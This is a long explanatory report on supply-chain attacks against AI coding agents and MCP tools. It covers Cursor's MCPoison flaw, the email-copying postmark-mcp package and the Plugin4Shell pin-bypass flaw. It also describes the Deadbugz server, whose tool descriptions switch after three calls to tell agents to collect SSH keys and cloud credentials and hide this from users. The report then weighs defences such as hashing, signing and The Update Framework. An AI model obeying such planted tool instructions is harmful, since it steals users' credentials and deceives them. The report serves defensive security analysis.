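The developer first agrees to connect the server, which means letting her client run a command on her laptop if the server is local, or contact an address if it is remote. The client may then ask her to approve individual tool calls. The November 2025 revision of the protocol required hosts to get explicit consent before using any tool. But according to a March 2026 blog post by the Model Context Protocol project, most clients treat installation itself as the sign of trust.

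An approval screen may also leave out part of what the model reads. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes instructions written in invisible characters in tool metadata, a trick that some malicious skills also use. A user could read the whole visible description and still approve instructions she had not seen.

### MCPoison: a new command under an approved name

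The code editor Cursor reads a project's MCP servers from a configuration file in the project folder. Each entry has a name, a command that starts the server, and the command's arguments. Developers often share project folders through GitHub, so one developer can add a server for the whole team.

Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, showed that Cursor tied a user's approval to an MCP entry's name alone. The researchers, from the security company Check Point, added an entry with a harmless command, approved it as the victim would, and then replaced the command with one that gave them remote control of the machine. Cursor ran the new command without asking, and again each time the victim opened the project. The researchers named the flaw MCPoison.

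According to the GCVE vulnerability record (2025), an attacker needed either permission to change the shared repository or access to the file on the victim's own machine. The repository permission is more worrying, because a stolen code-hosting token could provide it.

Researchers demonstrated MCPoison in a laboratory and took no real user's credentials. Tenable reports that nobody exploited the flaw before it was disclosed. An attacker could have used it to take a developer's SSH keys and cloud credentials.

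Check Point reported the problem on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3 on 29 July. Cursor now requires approval again after any change to an entry, even an added space. This was one of the easier kinds of change to catch because the old and new commands were both text on the user's own disk.

### postmark-mcp: the same tool with a hidden recipient

In September 2025, a developer published postmark-mcp on npm. It was a local MCP server that let agents send email through Postmark, a service companies use to send messages from their software, but Postmark had no part in it. The security company Koi discovered that version 1.0.16 included a new line of code that blind-copied outgoing messages to an address the developer controlled.

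Accounts of the earlier versions conflict, even within Koi's report. Its timeline says versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly, but another passage describes the developer copying Postmark's code, adding the malicious line and publishing the result, which suggests the package was harmful from the start. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) largely confirms the timeline. It compares the harmless version 1.0.15 with the malicious version 1.0.18 and finds that the hidden recipient is the only notable difference. The settings file that Snyk reproduces from 1.0.18 gives the version as 1.0.14, which may be a number the developer forgot to update or a copying mistake, but the direct comparison of the code is better evidence.

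The package was clean at first, but Snyk dates the first version to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September, which leaves only about two days for all the harmless versions. These dates do not match Koi's description of a tool that earns trust over months.

Koi's damage estimates are also doubtful. It cites 1,500 downloads "every single week", assumes that a fifth were in active use, and arrives at about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day, which it calls guesswork. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total, and the package was gone from npm by 25 September, ten days after it appeared. Some of those downloads probably came from automated systems that fetch each new version.

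The attacker took data that a credential gave access to, rather than the credential itself. In the code that Snyk published, the server reads the user's Postmark token from an environment variable and sends it only to Postmark. The copied emails could still contain other credentials, such as password-reset links, so Postmark suggested replacing any credentials that users had sent by email. Of the server's two sending tools, the one that fills in a prepared template did not add the hidden recipient. Since companies often send password resets from templates, the attacker may have received fewer of them than Koi feared.

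Approving each email would not have revealed the theft. The user would have seen the intended recipient, the subject and the text, because the server added the extra address only after receiving the call. The server's reply also listed only the intended recipient. A sandbox that allowed connections only to Postmark would not have stopped the copies either, because Postmark itself delivered them. The user's best chance of noticing was to check Postmark's log of sent messages.

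The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted him. As with the Paperclip skills, this did not affect copies people had already installed.

### Deadbugz: harmless for the first three calls

Whereas postmark-mcp's developer had to release a new version, the server in the Deadbugz campaign changed its tool descriptions automatically. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a report for the company Pillar Security, describes a server with two tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. The server counted each client's calls and, after the third, returned a tool list containing instructions for the agent to look for SSH keys, Amazon cloud credentials, command history and Kubernetes settings, and to hide this from the user. It returned similar directions to clients that requested its prompts, which are ready-made instructions that an MCP server can offer alongside its tools.

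Fogel triggered the change with harmless requests and found the same logic in the server's public source code. A reviewer who read the tool list and tried each tool once would have made only two calls and seen nothing wrong.

In 74 minutes on 10 August 2026, one GitHub account submitted 23 proposals to add the server to other people's AI and developer projects. Seventeen added the remote server to an MCP configuration file, the same kind of file that MCPoison abused. Four pointed to a hidden Python file on the developer's own machine, and two were for directories or listings. The maintainers had merged none of them when Fogel reviewed the proposals.

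Fogel reports no confirmed theft of credentials, although the server sent explicit instructions to hand them over. The attack depended on the agent obeying, and Fogel's test shows what the server sent but not how many agents would have obeyed.

### Tying an approval to a hash

Fogel recommends that clients save a fingerprint of each tool's definition when the user approves it. If the developer's client did this for the weather tool, it would save one content hash of the tool's name, its description and the command that starts the server. Later, it would compute the hash again, and if the result differed, it would withhold the tool and ask her to approve it again.

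The client would have to check the command separately, before running it. The client receives the description only once the server is running, so a malicious command like the one in MCPoison would already have run by the time the client could compute a combined hash.

| What changes after approval | Does the hash change? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the command, as in MCPoison | Yes | A useful prompt, if the check comes before the command runs |
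| The description gains instructions to find SSH keys, as in Deadbugz | Yes | A useful prompt |
| The author corrects a typo in the description | Yes | A false alarm |
| The schema gains an input for the contents of a private file | No | Missed, unless the hash also covers the schema |
| An unchanged command starts a newer version of a local package, as could happen with postmark-mcp | No | Missed, unless the client also checks the package's files |
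| A remote server's operator changes its code | No | Missed |

False alarms are hard to avoid because a hash shows that something changed but not whether the change matters. Tool authors may reword a description for a good reason, such as a model repeatedly choosing the wrong tool. A description that includes today's date would trigger a prompt every day. It is unclear how often false alarms would occur across real servers. A developer who already approves permission prompts without reading them would probably do the same with these.

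A client is safer hashing exactly the text that the model will receive. If it ignored differences in spacing and invisible characters to reduce the number of approval prompts, an operator could hide a new instruction in invisible characters without changing the hash. The client can instead make each prompt easier to answer by showing what has changed. Fogel suggests requiring the new approval before a changed tool can influence sensitive actions, which would let harmless tools keep working in the meantime.

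The prompt should also compare the new text with the version the developer originally read. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, warns of gradual drift, in which an operator makes a series of changes that each seem too small to matter.

### Why a hash cannot cover a remote server's code

A client can compute a hash only from data it has. For a local server, that can include the program's files, and pinning postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have kept out the hidden recipient. A remote server sends the client only tool lists and replies, so its operator can change the program while keeping the tool descriptions the same. Asking the server to report a hash of its own code would not help, because a dishonest operator could keep sending the old hash. Evidence of which program is running would have to come from something the operator doesn't control, such as hardware that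 signs a record of the program it has loaded.

*MCP rug-pull attack worries mount* (Mello, 2026) quotes Dan Graves of the security company WitnessAI, who argues that software suppliers solved this problem decades ago with checksums and signed packages. Those methods work for packages that users download and for tool descriptions, but not for a program that stays on its operator's machine.

Voice assistants had the same weakness. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) cites a study of more than 90,000 Amazon Alexa skills. The problems found in that study included changes to a skill's back end after approval.

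A user of a remote server can still limit the damage by giving the server only a key that works for one service and by keeping her other credentials where the agent can't access them.

### What the current specification requires

The tools page of the specification's current revision, dated 28 July 2026, does not require clients to save a hash, check a signature or ask again when a tool's definition changes. A server may change its list of tools over time. If it has declared that it announces such changes, it should notify the clients that have subscribed to these notices, but a malicious operator can choose not to send one. The Unicode study reproduced this on a server built with the protocol's reference software kit. After the user's approval, the description of a tool for listing folders changed between the first and second request, and the client received no signal.

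One new rule does apply to Deadbugz. A server must not vary its tool list between connections, or as a side effect of other requests on the connection. The Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes introduces this rule alongside the removal of sessions, so its main purpose seems to be simplicity rather than security. Deadbugz, which appeared two weeks later, breaks the rule because its tool list changes after three calls. But a client that receives a new description cannot easily determine whether its own calls triggered the change or the operator updated the tool.

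Tool lists now also include a suggested limit on how long a client may keep its saved copy, five minutes in the specification's example. The model reads the old descriptions while the client uses that copy, so the client would only need to compare hashes at each new download to catch a changed description before the model reads it.

Most of the protections for users are recommendations. The Model Context Protocol specification advises clients to ask for confirmation before sensitive operations, show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, check replies before passing them to the model, and keep a log. It also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

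Clients must, however, distrust a tool's annotations unless they come from a trusted server. Annotations are optional hints about a tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads data. The project's March blog post says a client might skip its confirmation prompt for a tool that a trusted server marks as read-only. If the operator later adds that mark to a tool that deletes files, the client could run it without asking for confirmation, so a hash should cover annotations too. The post also notes that a server can supply false annotations, and recommends network controls or sandboxing where users need a guarantee.

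### ETDI: signed and versioned tools

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes adding the missing checks to the protocol. Under its Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, the provider uses a private key to sign the tool's complete definition, including the name, description, schema, version number and required permissions. The client verifies the signature with the provider's public key before showing the tool to the user or the model.

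The client then compares the definition with the one the user approved. If the version number is higher, the client prompts the user to approve the new definition. If the number is the same but the contents differ, the client records possible tampering and prompts the user again. If the number is lower, what happens depends on the host's policy. Unlike a plain hash, this method shows the user who issued a change and whether the provider announced it as a new version.

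Signatures would have been most useful against impersonation, because a client with Postmark's real public key could have shown that postmark-mcp came from someone else. Signatures would have done less about the hidden recipient, since the developer could have signed that version himself. Bhatt and colleagues also suggest including a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests a service accepts and the replies it returns. Adding the hidden recipient changed neither the requests nor the replies, so this hash would have stayed the same.

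In the paper's example, a wallpaper tool gains code that searches the user's documents for financial information and uploads them, while its version number stays the same. ETDI's signature and version checks would not detect this change if the provider left the signed definition and the API contract unchanged. The checks would also run too late to stop MCPoison, where the harm occurs when the client runs the command, before any server has sent a definition.

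Deadbugz is a better match for the design, but the paper is inconsistent about when a new version is necessary. It says in one place that any change to a definition requires one, and in another that only changes to "security-relevant aspects" such as permissions and the schema do. The narrower rule would cause fewer false alarms, but it does not mention descriptions, where Deadbugz put its instructions.

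Bhatt and colleagues also propose a policy engine that decides whether a tool may perform a particular action, such as reading a certain file. This could stop the wallpaper tool if every file access goes through the engine, but a local server that runs with the user's full rights can open the file directly. Bhatt and colleagues recognise this problem and want clients and servers certified or audited to make sure that nothing bypasses the checks, though they call this a significant undertaking.

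The paper also lists several drawbacks. Providers would have to protect their signing keys, because anyone who stole one could sign a malicious version, just as someone with a stolen publishing credential can release one. Checking tokens and consulting a remote policy engine would slow each call. Users would have to answer repeated requests for approval and understand the policies behind them. The paper links to a working implementation but doesn't measure the delay or how people respond to the prompts.

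Adoption may be the hardest part. PyPI's *Model Context Protocol Python SDK with ETDI Security* provides the design as a software package and is advertised as working with existing servers unchanged. That makes it easy to try, but most of those servers have no signatures. If a client accepts unsigned tools, an attacker can leave out the signature, but if it refuses them, its users lose access to most tools. A company that runs its own MCP servers could start refusing unsigned tools sooner, because it controls the signing keys and the code.

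## Plugin4Shell: plugins pinned to a reviewed version that was never checked

A content hash protects a user only if a program checks it against the files she received. On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw that made four widely used coding agents skip this check when they installed plugins: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Marketplaces had pinned plugins to exact, reviewed versions, but someone who controlled a plugin's repository could still supply different code, and the agent would report that it had installed the right version.

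### How a hash identifies a file

A hash function runs a fixed calculation on the numbers that make up a file and produces a short result that is always the same length. The same file gives the same result on any machine, but even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. This example applies a hash function called SHA-1 to two sentences that differ by one letter. Git, the version-tracking system most programmers use, has traditionally relied on SHA-1.

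| Text | SHA-1 hash, in groups of eight characters |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | 2fd4e1c6 7a2d28fc ed849ee1 bb76e739 1b93eb12 |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy cog | de9f2c7f d25e1b3a fad3e85a 0bd17d9b 100db4b3 |

Each of the 40 characters has 16 possible values, which gives about 1.5 × 10^48 possible hashes, too many for anyone to realistically alter a file by trial and error until it matches a particular one. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash by designing both together. Git now uses a version of SHA-1 that detects this technique, and many newer systems use the stronger SHA-256. Plugin4Shell did not depend on this technique or any other weakness in the hash.

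Git identifies each commit, or saved version of a project, by a hash. To compute it, Git hashes every file, lists the file names and their hashes, and hashes that list. It then produces the commit hash by hashing a short record containing the list's hash, the previous commit's hash, the author, the date and a message. If a weather plugin's developer changes one character in a script, the script's hash changes, which changes the list's hash and then the commit's. Two commits with identical files can have different hashes if their dates differ.

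Git also lets developers refer to commits by name. A branch, such as "main", is a name that moves to the newest commit as work continues. Without a pin, an installer normally takes the commit that the repository's default branch points to. Red Hat (2026) warns that a single malicious commit left on that branch reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterward.

### What a pin promises

A plugin marketplace for a coding agent is essentially a catalogue file. Each entry gives the address of a plugin, often a Git repository, and can include the full commit hash of one version. This hash, called a pin, is meant to ensure that the code that runs is the code the reviewers read.

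If reviewers approve the weather plugin in March and the marketplace pins that commit, a developer who installs it in May should get the March code, even if the author has since sold the repository or had the account stolen. Whoever controls the repository can add commits but cannot make altered code match the old hash. Pinning therefore directly addresses attacks like the Paperclip one, in which harmless skills changed after people had begun installing them.

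According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), GitHub explicitly promises in its documentation for the command-line version of Copilot that a pinned install is unaffected when a developer moves a branch or overwrites the repository's history.

### The comparison the agents left out

To install a pinned plugin, an agent downloads the repository and requests the pinned commit from Git. Git accepts names as well as hashes, and the repository's owner controls the names. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* shows that an owner could use this to make Git select a different commit. Git reported success because it had found a match, and the agents relied on that result without checking that Git had selected the pinned commit.

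After Git selects a version, the agent should get the hash of the commit now in the plugin's folder, compare it with the pin, and stop if they differ. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes this missing check as a one-line fix. The agent has to run the check before loading the plugin, since malicious code could copy a credential file within a second of running. Checking the requested hash would not help, because it was correct all along.

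Cursor made a similar mistake in MCPoison, where it stored the name of an approved entry but did not check whether the command under that name had changed. AIR's description of Plugin4Shell as the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem is therefore hard to accept. Its discovery of the same mistake in four competing products has a better claim to being new.

A marketplace could not fix the flaw by itself. It can list the correct hash in its catalogue, but the agent turns that hash into files on the user's computer. AIR notes that a marketplace could refuse plugins from hosts that allow the misleading names. This would exclude hosts that the agents officially support, and it would not protect Gemini CLI, which had a different version of the problem.

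### Who was exposed

An attack could work only if the user had an unpatched agent and a plugin from a repository that the attacker controlled. The attacker might be the plugin's author, someone who had stolen the author's account, or a new owner. An attack could work even if the marketplace's operators were honest.

GitHub blocks the kind of branch name used in the attack on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, so users of those tools were exposed only through plugins on other hosts, such as Bitbucket or a company's own Git server. In the German technology blog post *Plugin4Shell*, Sakis (2026) tells users of Copilot and Gemini CLI that anything on GitHub is protected. This is right for Copilot but too reassuring for Gemini CLI, because the attack on Gemini CLI used a name that GitHub does not block.

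These conditions make AIR's headline figure of "millions of agents affected" doubtful. Millions of people may use the four agents, but most were probably not running a pinned plugin from a host where the attack worked. Many plugins are on GitHub, and the owner of an unpinned plugin can change its code without this attack.

For someone who did meet the conditions, the danger was serious, because the altered plugin ran with the user's full rights.

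### How automatic updates removed the last click

After a person chooses to install a plugin, it can update without further action from her. According to Sakis, Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default.

AIR describes an attack that begins with a clean plugin passing review. Its author later submits a harmless update, and the marketplace approves it and changes the pin. Agents detect the new pin and fetch the plugin again. By then the attacker has set up the repository to supply different code, which the agents install instead of the approved update. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim does nothing.

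The pin thus helped deliver the malicious code, since a new pin triggered the agents' download. Turning off automatic updates would have let the user choose when to update, but as Sakis points out, a manual update would have been just as vulnerable. The user would have had no reason to hesitate, because the marketplace's record of the new version was accurate.

### How the four vendors responded

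AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and reported it to all four vendors in June. Anthropic released its fix on 16 June and confirmed it to AIR the next day. AIR verified OpenAI's fix on 12 August. Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages on 27 September.

| Agent | First fixed version | What the vendor made public | State on 27 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Release notes that do not mention the fix | Fixed |
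| Codex | 0.146.0 | A changelog line about verifying plugin checkouts | Fixed |
| GitHub Copilot | None | A statement that GitHub blocks the misleading branch names | No fix found |
| Gemini CLI | None | Google is retiring the program | Google will not fix it |

Anthropic fixed the flaw quickly but said very little about it. The nine release notes for version 2.1.179 cover matters such as scrolling and dropped connections, so an administrator who judges urgency from release notes could easily have postponed the update. Most users probably received it anyway, because Claude Code normally updates itself. Claude Code had reached version 2.1.278 by 21 September, according to Sakis.

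According to AIR, Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had not responded to it since June. GitHub's statement about branch names is accurate, but it describes a protection in GitHub's hosting service, not in Copilot, which also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere. Until Microsoft identifies a version that checks the installed commit, Copilot users have to assume that pinning can fail for plugins on other hosts. They can avoid the known attack by using only plugins hosted on GitHub.

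Google moved consumer users of Gemini CLI to a successor, Antigravity CLI, in June and confirmed on 4 August that it would not patch Gemini CLI. Restricting plugins to GitHub is not enough to protect people who still use the old program. Sakis recommends replacing the program, particularly on a machine that holds SSH keys and cloud tokens.

The Hacker News reported that on 18 September the flaw had no CVE number and none of the vendors had published an advisory. Digital Matters also looked for both and found neither. A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Many companies scan their computers for programs with listed vulnerabilities, and without an entry for this flaw, a scan may miss an old copy of Claude Code.

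### No known attack

Nobody has publicly reported a real attack that used Plugin4Shell. Sakis attributes this to The Register, which covered the flaw on the day AIR disclosed it, and later accounts do not describe an attack either. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because a victim would have had trouble noticing an attack. The agent recorded the expected pin, and an attacker could have removed the misleading name from the repository afterward. To detect an attack, an investigator would have to compare the installed files with a fresh copy of the commit the marketplace had pinned.

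Attackers do gain control of other people's repositories, the hardest of the conditions to meet. The attacker behind TrojanPony did so, but there is no evidence that the campaign used Plugin4Shell. The attacker had little need to, because anyone who installed from the compromised repositories without a pin would have received the altered files.

### Whether anyone had taken over the 925 skills

In the same disclosure, AIR refers to earlier research it called SkillJacking. It writes that 925 skills already in use "were hijacked out from under their maintainers" through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. This could describe a crime, a demonstration, or a count of skills that someone could have taken over.

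AIR's wording means the takeovers had happened. AIR does not say who carried them out, but it presents them as something its own researchers showed, directly after the landing-page experiment. Sakis also understands AIR to have reached the 925 skills itself. AIR therefore most likely took control of the repositories as a demonstration. Neither account describes criminals using the repositories, malicious code reaching the 134,000 agents, or anyone losing a credential.

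The 134,000 are probably agents that had one of the skills and could have received whatever the new owner published. That averages about 145 agents per skill, though a few popular skills may account for most of them. AIR is the only source for both numbers, and its disclosure also states that customers of its marketplace were not affected by Plugin4Shell.

Other researchers have found the same weakness on a smaller scale, in skills that were only open to takeover. CraftedSignal (2026) reports that Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 agent skills that depended on seven vulnerable repositories. The most popular skill had more than 2,000 downloads.

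CraftedSignal traces the problem to developers who rename their GitHub accounts. GitHub forwards visitors from the old address to the new one, so links in skill directories keep working and nobody notices that they are outdated. But the old account name becomes available again. If a stranger registers it and creates a repository with the same name as the original, the directories' links lead to the stranger's files. The original developer still controls the real repository and may see nothing unusual.

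A correctly checked pin is a good defence here, because the stranger cannot give altered code the pinned hash. Copying the old code would be harmless. If the new repository does not contain the pinned commit, the installation fails and the user is safe. Directories could also record GitHub's permanent number for each repository, rather than relying on a name that someone else can take over.

AIR presents Plugin4Shell as the next step after SkillJacking, with an attacker taking over a repository and then getting past the pin, but the two attacks combine only in some cases. If AIR took over its 925 skills through renamed GitHub accounts, as in the other study, the repositories were on GitHub, where the attack on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot did not work. In that case, the combination would have threatened users of Gemini CLI, or users of plugins on other hosts where an attacker had gained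 control another way.

### Checking the installed files separately

Users can hash the installed files themselves instead of relying on the agent's own check. Workloft, which had tested NVIDIA's scanner on its own skills, now does this for all 60 skills, plugins and local MCP packages on its main agent machine. *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a script that combines the hashes of every file in a package into a single hash. A scan recomputes the hashes at 4 a.m. each day and sends an alert listing any added, removed or changed files.

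The scan takes about six seconds and does not have to judge whether a change looks malicious. In Workloft's test it gave the right result in all ten cases, including one in which a file had become a link to a file of secrets. Seven cases involved suspicious changes, and the other three were a deleted skill, a harmless new skill and a case where nothing had changed. Workloft compared the scan with its existing configuration scan on six of the suspicious changes, and the existing scan had missed all six.

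This method would have revealed a plugin altered through Plugin4Shell, but possibly too late. If an automatic update arrived at 9 a.m., the malicious code could run for 19 hours before the next scan. The alert would also look much like one for a legitimate update, so someone would still have to read the changed files. Workloft normally waits 14 days before trusting a changed package, which gives other people time to find problems.

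Checking a plugin just before each use closes most of that gap. A design called Seal, described on samy-blog.pages.dev, records a SHA-256 hash of every file after the user reviews a plugin. The agent recomputes the hashes before it loads the plugin, and flags or blocks it if any byte has changed. Seal hashes the files on the user's machine, so it works even if Git delivered the wrong commit, provided the user read the files that arrived. However, the agent has to support the check, and the user has to review the plugin again after every legitimate update.

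### What a correctly checked pin leaves open

A pin preserves whatever the reviewers approved. That includes malware they missed, as with TrojanPony's fake skills, and careless code, such as a forgotten line that prints an API key.

A pin also doesn't cover content that a plugin fetches after installation, as AIR's landing-page skill did, or other software that a plugin installs during setup, unless that software has its own pins. Workloft includes the Python packages behind its local MCP server in its hashes, possibly for this reason, so they are covered too.

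Pinned code also doesn't receive fixes automatically. If the weather plugin's author removes the line that prints the key, the developer keeps the faulty version until someone reviews the new one and moves the pin. A company that pins 60 packages has to follow 60 sets of updates, and known bugs stay on its machines until it updates. Plugin4Shell was one of those bugs, and Sakis singles out people who had frozen Claude Code at an old version because it worked, which left them with a version that did not check plugin pins.

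## The Trust Wallet extension of December 2025: a malicious update through the official channel

Software pinned to one version misses security fixes until someone changes the version, which is one reason browsers update extensions automatically. On 24 December 2025, Chrome's automatic updates delivered a version of the Trust Wallet extension that stole the keys to its users' cryptocurrency. The attacker had obtained one of Trust Wallet's publishing credentials, so the update came through the official store under the company's name. Within two days, thieves had taken about $8.5 million.

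### How a leaked key became an official update

Trust Wallet belongs to the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and about a million people use its Chrome extension. According to Trust Wallet's post-mortem, an attack in November exposed secrets that its developers kept on GitHub. These gave the attacker the extension's source code and an API key for the Chrome Web Store.

Trust Wallet required someone to approve each release manually, but the store did not enforce this, so anyone with the API key could upload a build directly. The attacker modified the code of an earlier version and submitted it as version 2.68. It passed Google's review, and the store released it automatically. Bright Defense's *Trust Wallet Chrome Extension Breach Linked to $7 Million Crypto Theft* gives the release time as 12:32 UTC on 24 December, citing Trust Wallet's chief executive, Eowyn Chen.

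An outside analysis by Koi supports the claim that the attacker built this version elsewhere. Koi compared it with version 2.67 and found that an identifying field was missing from the new version's settings file. The new version also contained a cryptography module that could sign transactions, though Koi could not tell whether the attacker had used it.

### What the extension stole

Software can calculate all of a cryptocurrency wallet's private keys from its seed phrase, which is usually 12 words, so anyone who has the phrase can spend the money. BlockSec's *#7 Trust Wallet Incident* (2026) explains that the extension stored these phrases in encrypted form and decrypted them when the user unlocked it with a password or a fingerprint.

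The malicious code ran just after that step, so the encryption gave no protection. It collected the seed phrase of every wallet in the user's account, including those not in use, and put the phrases in a field labelled as an error message. The extension then sent them in an ordinary-looking usage report to a server whose name resembled Trust Wallet's. Early news reports warned only people who had typed a seed phrase into the extension, but Koi found that unlocking the extension once was enough to expose them.

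As with the JetBrains plugins, narrower permissions would not have helped, because a wallet has to read its own seed phrases. Installing the repaired extension did not protect wallets whose phrases the attacker already had. Victims could not cancel a stolen seed phrase the way a company can cancel a stolen API key, so each had to create a new wallet and move the money there before the thief took it.

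### How long it lasted and what it cost

Trust Wallet says the danger ended at 11:00 UTC on 26 December, about 46 hours after the release. It does not explain the cutoff, which applies even to people who still had version 2.68. The attacker's server had probably stopped receiving data by then, because volunteer researchers had been flooding it with traffic to protect users.

Two independent investigators raised the alarm on 25 December, after thieves began emptying wallets. Trust Wallet rereleased the clean version 2.67 as 2.69, because Chrome replaces an extension only with a higher-numbered version. Koi dates this release to 26 December, but CryptoSlate reports that the Chrome Web Store listing, which is better evidence, showed 25 December. The company published the clean version before it warned the public, so that people could update as soon as they heard. Some users who unlocked their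 wallets in the meantime may have lost money because of the delay.

The first estimates of the loss were $6 million to $7 million. The post-mortem reported a higher figure, about $8.5 million stolen from 2,520 wallet addresses. One person can own several addresses, so there may have been fewer than 2,520 victims.

Trust Wallet promised to repay the victims and soon received more than 5,000 claims, about twice the number of affected addresses. It attributes the excess to duplicates and fraud. Claimants must give the company government identification, and it planned to add a verification code to version 2.70 to help them support their claims. It is unclear how much Trust Wallet has repaid.

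### The link to the Shai-Hulud worm

Trust Wallet blames the November leak on Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads by itself). The worm first appeared in npm packages on 15 September 2025 and returned in November, when it infected 1,092 package versions by Patch Day Alert's count.

It spreads by stealing publishing credentials. InfoQ (2026) describes a later variant that ran while a developer was installing an infected package and searched her machine for cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, SSH keys and npm settings. It then looked up the other packages she maintained and published new versions containing the same malware. Each victim who maintained a package could therefore infect everyone who installed it.

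If the worm was responsible, the Trust Wallet case extends this chain from npm to another registry, because one of the secrets on the developers' accounts gave access to the Chrome Web Store. The company has "high confidence" that the worm was "likely" responsible. Its view carries some weight because it can check what its developers installed, but the post-mortem contains no logs and does not name the infected package.

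The other evidence is weak. Koi found a *Dune* quotation on the attacker's server, similar to references in the worm, but established no technical link, and anyone could have copied the quotation. The timing fits, since the server was ready by 8 December. But Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, suggested that the attacker was an insider, according to a news report that MEXC republished. An insider could also have had the source code and the API key, so the public evidence does not rule out an insider.

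Even if the worm stole the key, someone other than the worm's operator may have used it. The November version posted stolen secrets in public GitHub repositories, where a stranger could have found Trust Wallet's key. *TanStack and the provenance gap* counts more than 25,000 repositories from that wave.

### What a signature on an update proves

Most update systems rely on digital signatures, which ETDI would extend to MCP tools. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the publisher's private key signed exactly those bytes, but that person may not be the publisher, and the code may be malicious.

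For Chrome extensions, the signature reveals even less about the author. Google's *Verified uploads in the Chrome Web Store* (2025) explains that Google holds the signing key and signs each package automatically after upload, so version 2.68 had a valid signature. The file-storage company MEGA complained about this arrangement in 2018, after an attacker replaced its Chrome extension. In a statement that Tripwire quotes, MEGA said the same attack could not have worked on its Firefox extension, because MEGA signed that one itself.

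Since May 2025, developers have been able to register their own public key with Google, which then rejects any upload that lacks their signature. Trust Wallet does not mention this option, and the attacker's success with a leaked API key suggests that the company had not turned it on. The option would have helped only if the developers had stored their private key separately from the GitHub secrets that leaked. Push Security also proposes requiring a second developer to publish any extension that the first uploads.

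An attacker may not need to steal a signing key. In 2008, someone broke into a signing computer at the Linux company Red Hat and used it to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a widely used login program. Red Hat believed that the key never left the special hardware that stored it. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) treats this as equivalent to losing the key, because the user's software cannot distinguish the two cases.

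### The Update Framework

Samuel and colleagues wanted update systems to stay safe even after someone stole some of their keys. Among the systems they surveyed, those that signed their files relied on a single key. Their alternative, The Update Framework, divides the work among four roles with separate keys.

| Role | What it signs | How the project should keep its keys | What a thief could do with this role's keys alone |
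|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that belong to each role | Several keys, rarely used and very well protected | Take over everything |
| Targets | The hash and size of each update file | Several keys, stored separately | Nothing at once |
| Release | The current version of every list except the timestamp | One key is usually enough | Nothing at once |
| Timestamp | The identity of the newest release list | One key on a machine that signs automatically | Hide new updates for a limited time |

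When checking for an update, the user's software first downloads the small timestamp file. If this points to a new release list, the software fetches that list, then the targets list, and finally the update itself. It checks the signatures at each step and compares the hash of every file after the first with the expected hash. These checks would have caught the altered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, provided the signing keys were not in the same storage as the extension.

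A role can require signatures from any *t* of its *n* keys, so a thief with only *t* − 1 keys can do nothing. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The risk is then 5% with one key and 0.25% if the project requires both of two keys. If it requires any two of three, the risk is about 0.7%, but the project can lose a key without locking itself out. However, Samuel and colleagues warn that keys stored on the same machine are no safer than a single key.

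Expiry dates protect against an attacker who blocks updates rather than forging them. The attacker can keep sending an old signed list, so the user's software finds no update and a known flaw stays in place. In many systems, the timestamp file is meant to expire within about a day, after which the software can detect that something is wrong. This fails if the attacker can also set back the computer's clock.

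The software also rejects any list older than the last one it accepted, which stops an attacker from offering a genuine but outdated version with known flaws. Because the release list covers the whole repository, this can also protect packages the user has not installed yet.

The design is weakest when projects automate signing. In the paper's analysis, a thief without the root keys needs the targets, release and timestamp keys to send out malware. But many projects will let a server sign the release and timestamp files automatically whenever the targets list changes, so a thief who can upload a new targets list also gets the other two signatures. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that in this arrangement the targets role has "essentially full responsibility" for what users receive.

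A prototype for PyPI, which then had just over 8,000 libraries, gave each library its own targets role, so that a stolen key endangered only one library. The release list grew to about 1.5 megabytes, or 460 kilobytes compressed, roughly as much as Python's installer already downloaded on each run. But if a library had only one developer with one key, a worm that stole the key could still publish as that developer. To prevent this, Trust Wallet would have needed to require two people's signatures.

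### Credentials that expire, and records of the build

A stolen credential is less useful if it expires soon. npm permanently revoked its older "classic" tokens on 9 December 2025, according to Socket. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) gives new tokens that can publish packages a default life of seven days and a maximum of 90. The Chrome key leaked in November and the attacker used it on 24 December, at least 24 days later. A seven-day limit on that key would have stopped the attack, but a 90-day limit might not have.

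Trusted publishing removes the stored publishing token, so a worm on the developer's laptop has none to steal. The developer tells the registry which automated build job may publish a package. When that job runs, the build service confirms the job's identity and the registry accepts the upload. PyPI introduced the method in 2023, with tokens that last 15 minutes, but it still lets developers use longer-lived tokens. Since January 2024 it has also required two-factor login for all accounts.

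A build job can also produce a signed record, called provenance, showing which repository and job a package came from. If Chrome had required such a record from Trust Wallet's own build system, version 2.68 would have failed the check because the attacker built it elsewhere.

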